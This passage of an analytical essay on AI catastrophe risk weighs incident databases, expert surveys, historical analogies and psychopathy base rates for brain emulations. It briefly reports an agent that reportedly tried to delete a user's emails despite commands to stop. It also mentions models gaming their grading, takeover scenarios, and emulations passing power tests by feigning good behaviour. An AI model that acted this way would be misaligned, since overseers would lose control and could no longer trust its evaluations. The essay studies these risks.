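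Allmendinger and colleagues then narrowed the collection to 1,901 incidents that they could compare with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Malicious use fell to 8% of incidents and safety failures rose to 30%, so malicious use's share of these two categories fell from 77% to 21%. The main reason is that scammers' tools are often anonymous. For 1,706 of the 3,828 malicious incidents, the records listed no organization that had provided or deployed the AI, whereas the maker of a Tesla is easy to identify. Both percentages are right, but they describe different selections of incidents, and we have no reason to think that either selection resembles the catastrophes we care about.

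Editors' choices also affect incident counts. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, and Atherton (2026) grouped them by theme in *AI Incident Roundup*. The 27 scams, 25 political influence operations and 12 cases of synthetic sexual abuse were mostly deliberate. The 19 failures in formal records (such as invented citations in court filings) and the 18 involving robots, vehicles and other physical systems were mostly accidental. But 14 of the 25 political cases come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched for older ones. He warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

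An entry can also represent anywhere from one person to a hundred thousand. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025, which covered somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025 cases in total.

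As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a raw count combines how readily people report harm, how much they use AI, and how often each use goes wrong. Databases built from news also favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English. The growing share of deliberate harm could mean that deepfakes are becoming more common, or that journalists find them more interesting than faulty hiring programs. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers failures of AI agents, rules out using its records to estimate how common such failures are.

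Even a perfect count of these harms would mostly cover cases that don't show how dangerous AI is likely to be made. Someone who clones a voice to rob a grandmother wants a program that follows his instructions, and usually gets one. That is misuse, which is neither the accidental nor the deliberate creation of dangerous AI. The accidental cases are not much more relevant. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent can embarrass a lawyer, but anyone can stop it by closing the window.

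The 11 incidents that Atherton groups under agents and cybersecurity are more relevant. In at least six, people tricked an AI or used one in an attack. In another, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an AI alignment director at Meta despite commands to stop. This is a very small example of the kind of failure that could make AI dangerous by accident.

These databases are full of small harms because small harms are common. If anyone ever makes a dangerous AI, it will add one entry, and the many earlier entries about scams will be little help in explaining how it came about. Some of the most useful reports may also stay secret. California requires a handful of leading developers to report loss-of-control events, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the law does not require anyone to publish the reports.

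### What researchers expect

A survey can ask directly about catastrophes that have not happened. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to estimate the probability of each of five explanations:

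- A single superintelligent AI takes control.
- Many AI systems seek influence until people can no longer control them.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people gradually lose the ability to steer toward what they really want.
- AI makes a war between humans more likely or more destructive.
- Somebody misuses AI on purpose.

The survey also included an option for any other scenario. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

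The survey is useful as history, but it can't be used to estimate the accidental share. Three of the five scenarios are about losing control, and people tend to spread their probability over the options they see, so a list with three kinds of misuse might have produced a different total. The misuse option also includes a murderer using an AI that obeys him perfectly. The survey predates ChatGPT, and no respondent had seen a language model break into a real company.

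A much bigger survey shows how strongly wording affects the answers. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some people how likely it was that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely *human inability to control* advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second figure should be no higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The risk from other causes can't be estimated by subtracting one median from the other, since the result would be minus 5%.

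Respondents to the same survey also rated how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern. The scenario in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe was not in the top five. These answers don't contradict the 10%, because people can reasonably worry more about a smaller disaster that they consider more likely. But someone could quote this survey in support of either side.

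Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has come closer to separating accidental from deliberate danger. In *My views on "doom"* (2023), he gave a 22% chance that AI would take over and an 11% chance that most humans would die because of a takeover. He gave a further 9% chance that most humans would die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, around the time people built powerful AI. He said his numbers changed from day to day. Most of the 9% is presumably people killing each other with weapons that work as intended, but the takeover figure could also include an AI that somebody released on purpose, so we can't calculate the accidental share from these numbers.

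Christiano sounded more worried in November 2026. Forbes Australia reported that he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. He was worried that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that models are learning to game the grading. Karnofsky's account of how dangerous AI could arise by accident starts with the same problem. If Christiano is right, the accident rate is high, and accidents should make up a larger share of cases unless deliberate attempts have also become more common. But this is one person's judgment, and he gave no matching estimate for the risk from people who want a takeover.

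### Germs

Laboratory accidents are common and usually minor. In a review in *The Lancet Microbe*, Blacksell and colleagues (2023) found reports of 309 people infected in laboratories between 2000 and 2021, eight of whom died, and of germs escaping from laboratories 16 times. The larger historical cases include both accidents and attacks.

| Event | Accident or attack | Approximate harm |
|---|---|---|
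| Japanese army's germ warfare in China, 1930s and 1940s | Attack | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of deaths |
| Return of an old influenza strain, 1977 | Probably an accident | 700,000 deaths |
| Anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union, 1979 | Accident | At least 66 deaths |
| Salmonella in Oregon salad bars, 1984 | Attack | 751 people ill, no deaths |
| Anthrax letters in the United States, 2001 | Attack | 5 deaths, 17 other people ill |
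| Brucella leak at Lanzhou in China, 2019 | Accident | More than 10,000 people infected |

In these cases, the more severe events weren't clearly more likely to be deliberate. The deadliest accident was far worse than either attack by a small group, and only an army deliberately caused comparable harm. The source of the 1977 virus is uncertain. It was almost identical to strains from the 1950s, so it had probably been kept in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015) think it is more likely to have come from a vaccine trial than a laboratory leak, but either would be an accident.

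This record is compatible with the earlier estimate that well-intentioned accidents make up only about 5% of the risk from the very worst germs, because the germs that escaped were mostly natural. But 5% is probably much too low for AI, since companies can profit from building very capable systems, while hardly anyone has a commercial reason to make germs as dangerous as possible.

A contagious germ resembles a dangerous AI in one important way, since whoever releases it can't call it back. But anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the outbreaks from the letters and the Sverdlovsk leak both ended by themselves.

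### Computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without help. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that was supposed to spread quietly. It checked whether a computer already had a copy, but Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he had it install another copy one time in seven anyway. That was far too often, and the copies piled up and severely slowed about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. A friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that few people received them in time. Morris would surely have accepted perfect control over his program, so this was an accident, though a reckless one.

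The most expensive worms since then have been malicious. WannaCry, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit more than 200,000 computers with ransom demands in 2017. A month later, Russian military intelligence aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also crippled the shipping company Maersk and reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion.

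So intent seems to rise with severity for worms, but counting only worms or malware leaves out most accidents, because people seldom write a worm for a harmless purpose and "malware" is malicious by definition. If we count software disasters of every kind, accidents are among the worst. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, and the insurer Parametrix estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. AI is much more like ordinary software than like worms in this respect, because most people who build it want it to be useful.

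NotPetya supports the argument that someone who wants destruction can tolerate mistakes. Its makers wanted to cause damage, and the worm did so, but it also caused a lot more in places they had not chosen. They needed much less control over their software than a company that sells software does. But the worm could not improve itself or resist the people cleaning it up, and companies recovered by restoring their backups.

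### Aircraft

An airliner is a powerful machine that thousands of vetted professionals use every day for ordinary purposes. In that respect, it is more like a leading company's AI than a germ or a computer worm is. In PlaneCrashInfo's list of the causes of fatal airliner crashes since 1950, sabotage accounts for a little under a tenth, including bombs, hijackings and shootdowns. Pilot error, mechanical failure and bad weather account for nearly all the rest.

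Deliberate crashes make up a larger share of the worst air disasters than of crashes in general. By the usual count, eight crashes have killed more than 300 people, and three of those were deliberate: the two planes that hijackers flew into the World Trade Center in 2001 and the bombing of an Air India flight in 1985. The World Trade Center attacks killed about 2,750 people, while the worst accident, a collision on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killed 583. Eight cases are too few to measure a trend precisely, but there is good reason to expect one, because hijackers can choose a target where many people will die, such as a skyscraper.

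The deliberate share also grew as flying became safer. In 2015 the International Air Transport Association counted four fatal accidents, with 136 deaths. It excluded two other crashes because they were apparently deliberate. A Germanwings copilot had flown his plane into a mountain, and a bomb had probably destroyed a Russian Metrojet plane over Egypt. Those two crashes killed 374 people, or 73% of the deaths in all six crashes. That was an exceptionally bad year for deliberate crashes, but their share could hardly have been so high in the 1950s, when so many planes crashed by accident. In the share formula, reducing *a* while *d* stays about the same also raises the deliberate share.

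AI companies today are presumably closer to aviation in its early decades than to aviation in 2015. Airlines became safe by investigating thousands of crashes, which they could do because each crash killed a limited number of people. AI developers can learn from small failures in the same way, but not from an irreversible catastrophe.

Another difference makes the deliberate share look too high. A hijacked plane goes where the hijacker steers it, so the attacks of 2001 were misuse by the definitions used here. The deliberate route is more like sending up a plane that nobody can control, which very few people have wanted to do.

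### How far this evidence goes

The repository's tie and the incident databases should barely affect an estimate of a/(a + d), the accidental share of the danger. The databases do show that when a tool for deception becomes cheap, plenty of people soon use it against others. But fraud is more profitable than destroying the world, so this is weak evidence about how many people would want a dangerous AI. The surveys are more relevant, and give good reason to distrust anybody who is nearly certain that the share is close to 0 or 1. They can't narrow the estimate much further, because they combine misuse with the deliberate release of something uncontrollable.

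Aviation is a better starting point, at least for companies that keep their best models to themselves. Accidents account for more than 90% of fatal crashes and for five of the eight worst, which suggests that between 60% and 90% of dangerous AI would be made by accident. This estimate is rough, but the known differences between aviation and AI mostly suggest a higher share, since hijackers want planes that obey them and AI developers have much less experience with safety than airlines do. Once anyone can download a capable model, the comparison with aviation fails because nobody vets the people who run the model as airlines vet pilots. Computer worms might then be a better guide, and the worst of those were deliberate.

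## One emulated mind compared with a population of people

Aircraft and worms are indirect guides to AI, but the human population is a more direct guide to whole brain emulations. An emulation would start with the character of the person it copies, and psychologists have measured how common certain dangerous traits are. If one person in a hundred is dangerous, an emulation of a randomly chosen person has a 99% chance of not being dangerous. Nobody can calculate a similar figure for an AI of a completely new design, because there is no population of such AIs to count.

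If each person has the same 1% chance of being dangerous, then by the at-least-one formula a thousand people chosen at random would almost certainly include someone dangerous. So would the much larger number who might one day download a powerful AI. Even so, a single emulated mind may not be safer than a crowd, because the 1% comes from people with ordinary amounts of power, and a crowd also contains hundreds of decent people who might stop the dangerous ones.

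### How common psychopathy is

The trait people usually worry about is psychopathy, a combination of callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults, leaving out studies of prisoners and patients, and estimated that 4.5% had it. The estimate was only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised or its shorter version, which a clinician scores after an interview, compared with 5.4% in studies that used other methods, mostly self-report questionnaires.

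Psychologists usually treat the checklist as the best measure, so 1.2% is the better starting point, but it is uncertain, with a margin of error from 0 to 3.7%. The checklist was also designed for prisoners and gives points for juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so it could miss a callous person who has never been caught.

The pooled rate also varied by group, from 1.9% in community samples to 8.1% among university students and 12.9% among people at work. The last figure comes from only three studies, of 668 managers, purchasing staff and advertising workers. Since seven of the 16 samples were of students, the overall 4.5% is probably too high for the general public.

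No natural line separates psychopaths from everyone else. Berluti, Ploe and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and Correlates of Psychopathy in the General Population*, gave a questionnaire to 289 people chosen to represent American adults, and the scores formed a bell curve. Any percentage therefore depends on a chosen cut-off, which helps explain why figures for some groups have reached 21%, as *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* notes. The usual cut-off on the Psychopathy Checklist, 30 points out of 40, was not chosen to identify which people would be safe with superhuman power.

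### Psychopaths and people who want a catastrophe

Psychopathy predicts violence. *Psychopathy is a neglected public health problem* (2026) cites a British study in which people with psychopathy made up 0.7% of the population but accounted for 17.5% of violent incidents over five years, 25 times their share of the population. Other people still accounted for more than four fifths of the incidents. In *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo combined earlier reviews covering about 77,000 people and found a correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and measures such as aggression and reoffending, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They consider this strong for psychiatry, but it leaves most of the differences between people unexplained. Some tests also count past offenses as symptoms of psychopathy, which can make the link look stronger than it is.

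Wanting a catastrophe is much rarer than being violent, and psychopathy is an even worse guide to it than to violence. Most psychopaths presumably want money, status or excitement, all of which require the world to continue. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* compares people in the top 5% of psychopathy scores with similar people who scored lower. ("Social discounting" means caring less about people's welfare the less close they are to you.) The high scorers cared less about others, but such indifference is different from wanting everyone dead.

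A psychopathy test can also miss dangerous people. A negative utilitarian who wants to end all suffering by ending all life may be deeply compassionate, and an apocalyptic believer may be a devoted parent. Neither would score high on the test. Even among people convicted of homicide, only about 28% reached the psychopathy checklist's cut-off, according to a review that Sanz-García and colleagues cite.

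Indifference might be enough to make an emulation dangerous, though. A callous person with ordinary abilities can ruin a company or a family, but not humanity. If the same person could think a thousand times faster than everyone else and wanted to be in charge, other people would be in the position of the humans facing Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer, which doesn't hate them either. So the share of people who would be dangerous if they became extremely powerful must be far larger than the share who would set out to build a destructive AI. It could be near the 1% rate for psychopathy, or well above it. The calculations below use 1%, a round number in a plausible range, for the share of people who would be dangerous with that much power.

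### A thousand people and a thousand copies

In 2010 an advocate of emulation asked readers of an internet forum to compare two worlds. World A builds one AI that its best scientists believe is friendly, gives it the best psychiatric examination they can devise, and connects it to the internet. World B emulates a thousand of its best engineers, physicists, psychologists, philosophers and businesspeople. The advocate preferred World B because its failures would be easier to survive. If some of the thousand were sociopaths, the rest could stop them, and it was very unlikely that anyone would choose too many sociopaths to stop by accident.

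If 1% of people were dangerous, a thousand different people would include 10 dangerous ones on average, and usually between 4 and 17. The chance of 50 or more would be less than one in a billion billion. Even at the 12.9% rate from the workplace studies, the average would be 129, and a dangerous majority would be practically impossible.

But World A and World B differ in both the kind of mind (machine or human) and the number of minds (one or a thousand). Emulation can separate these differences, because someone could also fill World B with a thousand copies of one physicist. If she is dangerous, which has a 1% chance, all thousand copies are dangerous. If she isn't, none of them is, at least to begin with. The average number of dangerous emulations is still ten (1% of 1,000), but the actual number at the start is either zero or a thousand.

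A company would probably do something in between, such as emulating ten people and making 100 copies of each:

| A thousand emulations made from | Average number dangerous | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least 50 | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 different people | 10 | 99.996% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 10 people, 100 copies each | 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% | Practically zero |
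| 1 person, 1,000 copies | 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If one dangerous emulation is enough to cause a catastrophe, the thousand copies are by far the safest choice, and the thousand different people are almost certain to cause one. If a catastrophe requires a majority, the copies are the worst choice. With these numbers, the thousand different people become safer than the copies once a catastrophe requires at least 19 dangerous emulations, less than 2% of the population. If it requires 50, the mixture of ten people is the worst of the three, because there are ten chances to choose a dangerous person and one such choice produces 100 dangerous copies.

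We can't use the base rate to judge whether one mind is safer than many until we know how many dangerous minds it takes to cause a catastrophe. That depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage. If any emulation could design a germ that kills billions before the others noticed, we would have to worry about even one dangerous emulation. If such an attack needed a great deal of money, computing power and cooperation, 990 decent emulations could refuse to supply them. The advocate of World B assumed that defense would have the advantage, as it roughly does among people today, but gave no reason why that would continue.

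The number of dangerous emulations would also grow. If the ten doubled their number every day and the other 990 made no copies, the dangerous ones would outnumber the rest on the seventh day. A decent majority can therefore restrain the minority only if it controls who can make copies or is willing to copy itself just as fast.

Copies might also work together better than strangers. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition would favor groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thinks such groups could increase the risk that human values are overridden, but could also make it easier to solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. A thousand dangerous copies would probably be worse than a thousand dangerous strangers, because the strangers would have to worry about being betrayed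 by each other. By the same reasoning, a thousand copies of a trustworthy person would work well as a police force.

World B's advocate admitted that it has another drawback. If the sociopaths did win, they could cause more suffering than an ordinary misaligned AI that took over, because a paperclip maximizer, for example, would not aim to torture anyone.

### "Civilization endures"

A similar argument appeared in a 2015 discussion, *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, where people collected the best reasons not to fear AI. Jacob Cannell argued that any practical AGI would be roughly like a brain, so people could raise it safely the way they raise children. When someone replied that sociopaths exist, Cannell answered that they do, "and yet civilization endures", and that developers could avoid copying them. He added that the argument was meant to be about an AI that threatens everyone's existence,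 not a few evil AIs in a large population.

His opponent argued that a good upbringing could not be enough. Between 2% and 5% of human children turn out badly even when people raise them as human children. A sociopath's brain differs from other brains by only a few mutations, and an AI would differ far more.

The 2–5% is close to the measured rates of psychopathy, but those rates include people who had terrible childhoods, so they don't show how many children turn out badly no matter how their parents raise them. The bell curve that Berluti and colleagues found also makes it doubtful that a few mutations turn an ordinary person into a sociopath, since such mutations ought to produce two separate groups. The objection is stronger against a new kind of AI than against an emulation of an adult, because the adult's upbringing is over and we can see how the person turned out.

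Cannell's reply is good evidence that a population can survive having a few percent of dangerous members when nobody is much more capable than anybody else. Survival is a low standard, though, since civilization also survived the dictators of the twentieth century, under whom tens of millions of people died. The best answer to Cannell seems to come from another participant in the same discussion, who argued that nobody could safely raise a human who was able to keep multiplying their own abilities and to survive without society. Sociopaths today have to sleep, and they need employers, doctors and customers.

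The blogger Tim Tyler objected in 2010 to using human minds. He called humans psychopaths and thought it would be terrible to put brains that nobody understands in charge, because this would remove a safeguard. He expected engineered AI to be much easier to configure and control.

Calling humans in general psychopaths is a large exaggeration by any of the counts above. Tyler's expectation about engineered AI has also proved too hopeful, since Anthropic could not fully explain the behavior of Mythos 5. We at least have thousands of years of experience with people. But Tyler was right that this experience includes very little evidence that anyone can be trusted with unlimited power, and he correctly predicted that engineered AI would arrive long before emulations.

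### What happens to people who get power

A base rate is useful only if the new case resembles the cases it was drawn from. The psychopathy studies covered students, managers and householders, who would live perhaps eighty years among people about as clever as they were. In *The Age of Em*, his book about a society of emulations, Robin Hanson expects most emulations to think much faster than humans and to reproduce by exact copying, often in whole teams. *3. Uploading* argues that emulations would not be aligned with us or with each other, because humans are not aligned with other humans. People who want different things can live together because laws and neighbors restrain them, but these restraints work less well on someone the police can't outthink or catch.

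Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that power corrupts. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had people act as leaders who divided money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. They did this more often when they had more followers or more freedom to choose. In a second experiment, people who had scored well for honesty behaved better at first, but over time their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

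Other work suggests that the effect of power depends on the person. Katherine DeCelles and colleagues (2012) found that power made people less selfish if being moral was an important part of how they saw themselves, and more selfish if it wasn't. Both sets of experiments were very different from running the world, because the stakes were small and the participants' power was temporary. They give us reason to expect more bad behavior from an emulation than from the same person in an office, but they don't show how much more.

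Historical cases involve higher stakes but are a worse sample. People who have held absolute power often abused it, but most of them had fought for it or inherited it, and someone willing to kill for a throne was probably dangerous before reaching it. The 12.9% rate in the workplace studies has the same problem. Callous people may be more likely to rise in organizations, or organizations may make people callous, and three small surveys aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

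Even a modest corrupting effect of power would matter more than the base rate of dangerous people. Suppose psychopathy makes 1% of people dangerous from the start, and great power would corrupt 10% of the others. The chance that one emulation becomes dangerous is then 10.9%, and psychopathy accounts for less than a tenth of it. One participant in the 2010 debate remarked that even the friendliest human can be angry and abusive on a bad day. Most people apologize afterward, but an emulation might be able to do something irreversible before it calmed down.

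A group of a thousand could withstand 109 dangerous members if power corrupted each person independently and defense had the advantage. It could not withstand a cause that affected nearly everyone. If there were a 10% chance that life as an emulation makes almost anyone contemptuous of slow biological humans, there would be a 10% chance of losing the decent majority. Choosing a thousand different people would then be little better than making a thousand copies, just as several companies using the same faulty training method would all fail together. However, the thousand would at least start with peers who ran at their own speed and could object to what they were doing, while a single emulation would have no such peers. The base rate is therefore least reliable for a single emulation, where it seems most reassuring because one ordinary person is probably fine.

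Time is another difference. At a thousand times human speed, an emulation would live through ten years in less than four days. In a year it would live through a thousand, and psychologists have never studied a person that old. In a 2025 debate, one participant pointed out that his values had changed in the last ten years and that a much faster copy would soon diverge from him. The other side replied that people mostly approve of how their values have changed. They do, but they judge the change by the values they have now, so almost any change would pass. The emulation's approval of its own values would also do little to reassure other people, who would care whether it was still decent.

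Short lives would reduce this problem. Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a brief task, and a copy that runs for one afternoon has little time to change. But in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point", though she thinks it may help people build safe AI. If faulty or altered emulations soon follow the faithful ones, figures from ordinary people will apply less and less to emulations.

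### Choosing and testing a person

Nobody would emulate a person at random. Developers could look for someone with a long record of kindness, which should bring the risk well below 1%. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, wrote that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, humane, and loyal to the existing order or to humanity. (These could conflict. Under a cruel government, a humane person might not be loyal to the existing order.)

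Other pressures would work against careful selection. In one survey, people with more Machiavellian traits were much more approving of mind uploading, and people with more psychopathic traits were slightly more approving. People who approve of uploading won't necessarily volunteer for it, but the first volunteers may still be more calculating than average. If scanning destroys the brain, many volunteers may already be dying. A company would want someone productive and ambitious, and a rich founder might choose himself.

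Testing an emulation could be much easier than testing a person. Hanson's post *Shulman On Superorgs* quotes Shulman's suggestion that copies could go through exhaustive psychological testing and staged situations while observers study their software directly. A tester could start the same copy a hundred times and offer it a different temptation each time, and it would not remember the other runs. Emulations in a group could also agree in advance to be deleted after a limited time.

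Suppose that one person in 100 is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. Someone who passes then has about a 0.11% chance of being dangerous, or one in 890. That is a large improvement for a single emulation, or for a thousand copies of one person. But a group of a thousand different people who passed would still have a 67% chance of including someone dangerous. To get that below 1%, the test would have to catch about 99.9% of dangerous people. If one dangerous person is enough to cause a catastrophe, a test that makes a few minds fairly safe can still be far too weak for a large population.

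We have no good reason to assume that a test would catch even 90%. As Gillespie and colleagues note, psychopathic people tend to hide their problems by appearing well adjusted. The best existing measures predict ordinary violence only moderately well, even though psychologists can check those predictions against police records. Nobody can check a test of how people would behave with superhuman power, because no one has ever had it. Developers could stage an offer of power, but this helps only if the emulation believes the offer is real, and a clever person who knows that developers test emulations would have reason to behave well whenever they were offered power. Reading the person's intentions directly from the software would avoid this problem, but we might be able to run a brain without understanding it.

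### Emulating a few people or everyone

The 2025 debate began with a proposal to make emulation the main approach to alignment. Its advocate argued that a copy of you is the only kind of powerful mind likely to share your values, and wanted to emulate more than ten people once the technology had passed enough tests, and eventually perhaps everyone. The advocate expected that if a few were evil sociopaths, the others would band together to enforce norms, as people do now.

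If 1% of people are dangerous and ten are emulated, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten is dangerous and almost no chance that most of them are. But one critic said that some people would be as great a threat as any rogue AI even if their emulations were perfect, and that at least one person somewhere would lovingly recreate Hell and start damning people to it. If only one person in a billion is like that, emulating everyone would still include about eight of them. The advocate thought this was a much smaller risk than unaligned AI. That may be right, but it depends on the other eight billion being able to stop those eight.

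Another critic worried that the owner of a private server could do anything to the emulations on it without anyone finding out. Democracies remain fairly decent partly because citizens could overthrow a government that abused them, but emulations on a private server could not overthrow its owner. A decent majority elsewhere would not help the victims, so one cruel owner is enough to cause this kind of harm. The advocate answered that people would do an enormous amount of planning before emulation became practical. He conceded that the human record is not great, since we have factory farms despite laws against cruelty to animals. Surveillance might be easier in a society of emulations, but the abuses could be far larger.

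The advocate was willing to choose the first few batches of people carefully for their skill at philosophy, to avoid locking in a mistake. A third critic, who feared what people might do with the resources of whole galaxies, thought this would help but would create a political problem. For example, good philosophers are disproportionately atheists, and billions of religious people would object to a mostly atheist first batch. He also asked why the first batch would emulate anybody else once it had power. The advocate could not guarantee that it would. He said that if he were in that batch, he would not seize control and would probably upload a lot of rationalists next, members of the online community where the debate took place.

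A small group of people to emulate is easier to screen, but it gains power over everyone outside it, and its members are likely to choose people like themselves. Their mistakes would then be less independent than those of a thousand strangers. Emulating everyone leaves no room for screening but gives nobody such a large advantage. A compromise would be to emulate a large and varied group on the same day and run them all at the same speed. The first team to succeed would then have to keep its emulation switched off until the others were ready, even though its competitors might not do the same.

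## What this means for the risk of whole brain emulation

The main reason to trust an emulation is that we know the person it copies. That is less reassuring if the copy is inaccurate, if somebody alters it later, or if the wrong person gets hold of it. These problems are unlikely to arise soon, because nobody has yet faithfully emulated a worm.

### Where the technology stands in 2026

The largest brain completely mapped so far, by number of neurons, belonged to a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published its wiring diagram in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The diagram includes over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many.

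Within two weeks, people were posting videos of virtual flies playing Doom and trading cryptocurrency, and Mineault (2026) responded in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly. The wiring diagram shows how many connections run between neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the neurons' electrical properties. Several of the projects made up for the missing information by training flexible software on top of the wiring. The maker of the fly that played Beat Saber, a rhythm game, said it had learned one track and could not play others.

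Scientists have had a complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm, for nearly four decades, but they still can't fully emulate the worm. According to the 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the best simulation of the whole animal can crawl, but it can't learn and doesn't copy any particular worm. In 2024, researchers simulated 86 billion neurons, but these were simplified, weren't modeled on any particular person's brain, and ran at about 1/120 of real-time speed on 14,000 chips.

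Some parts of the work are getting much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 for the original worm wiring diagram and costs roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. AI may remove most of the checking cost. However, no method has yet recorded every signal from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away.

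Most people who have compared AGI and whole brain emulation expect AGI to come first. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5–10. It estimates that even with superhuman AI helping, a human emulation would take about another year, because somebody would still have to grow neurons, practice on mice and slice up a brain. The risks below therefore depend on a technology that may arrive late or never.

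An early emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed, according to the memo's rough figures. That is very different from the mind that lives a thousand years in one year, and it makes several of the risks smaller, at least at first.

### Copies that are slightly wrong

An emulation has to reproduce how neurons respond to each other from moment to moment and how their connections change over hours, days and weeks as the person learns. According to the memo, the moment-to-moment behavior is fairly tractable, but the rules for long-term change are the critical uncertainty. Imaging individual connections under a microscope destroys the tissue, so nobody can watch the same connections in an intact brain over a week.

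Small errors in these rules could matter a lot. People can lose large amounts of brain tissue and still talk and think, but modest chemical changes affect their character. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, sedatives such as Valium impair memory, and a tiny variation in a single enzyme measurably affects how people think. According to the memo, a slightly wrong emulation would therefore probably resemble someone who has taken a drug for years, recognizable but with changes such as a different personality and less control over their emotions. The memo adds that the emulation could quite possibly be "effectively drunk or insane".

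An emulation that is obviously insane is not very dangerous, because its makers would notice and turn it off. An error that damages empathy or judgment but leaves intelligence intact is more worrying. Injuries to the front of the brain sometimes do this to biological people, who become reckless and callous but still do well on intelligence tests. Nobody knows what share of copying errors would have this effect. Zanichelli and colleagues report that current models mostly omit neuromodulation, the chemical signaling that adjusts how whole groups of neurons behave. Since dopamine and serotonin work this way, the omission could easily affect mood and motivation.

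Tests might also be run too early to catch some errors. If only the rules for long-term change are wrong, the emulation will seem normal on its first day. Its family could interview it for hours and be satisfied, and problems would develop over the following weeks. A three-month test would probably catch more errors, but at $40,000 an hour it would cost nearly $90 million, and a company with a close competitor might stop after a week. A partial solution is to replace each copy every evening with a fresh one from the same saved state. Errors would then have only a day to accumulate, but the emulation could never learn anything that took longer than a day.

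### Making emulations smarter

Even a perfect copy would be only as clever as the original. A company that wanted something cleverer could make thousands of copies, alter each at random, test them, keep the best, and repeat. This is evolutionary search, and it works without anyone understanding the brain.

Nobody knows which parts of a brain produce intelligence and which produce decency, so a search that selects only for intelligence will probably change an emulation's values too. One writer who considered a world where emulations arrive before other advanced AI thought this was the main way they could go wrong. If each round of selection has a 5% chance of destroying the emulation's concern for other people, the chance that the concern is gone after twenty rounds is 64%. Any resulting catastrophe would be an accident, because nobody would have wanted that change.

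The same writer suggested that developers could leave long gaps between rounds, so that the improved minds have time to work out how to change themselves without losing their values, or stop after a few rounds and have the slightly smarter minds design a safe AI of another kind. If long gaps cut the risk to 1% a round, the chance that the emulation loses its decency over twenty rounds would fall from 64% to 18%. But neither precaution works if a rival skips it, so the writer thought the technology would be safer under a monopoly or heavy regulation.

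The first people to be emulated may not be cautious. Early scanning will probably destroy the brain, so the first volunteers will be people who tolerate a lot of risk. Most random changes to a brain make it worse, so an emulation that tries to improve itself by testing random changes has to accept creating and deleting many damaged versions of itself. People horrified by this would refuse, and they are probably the people we would most want in charge.

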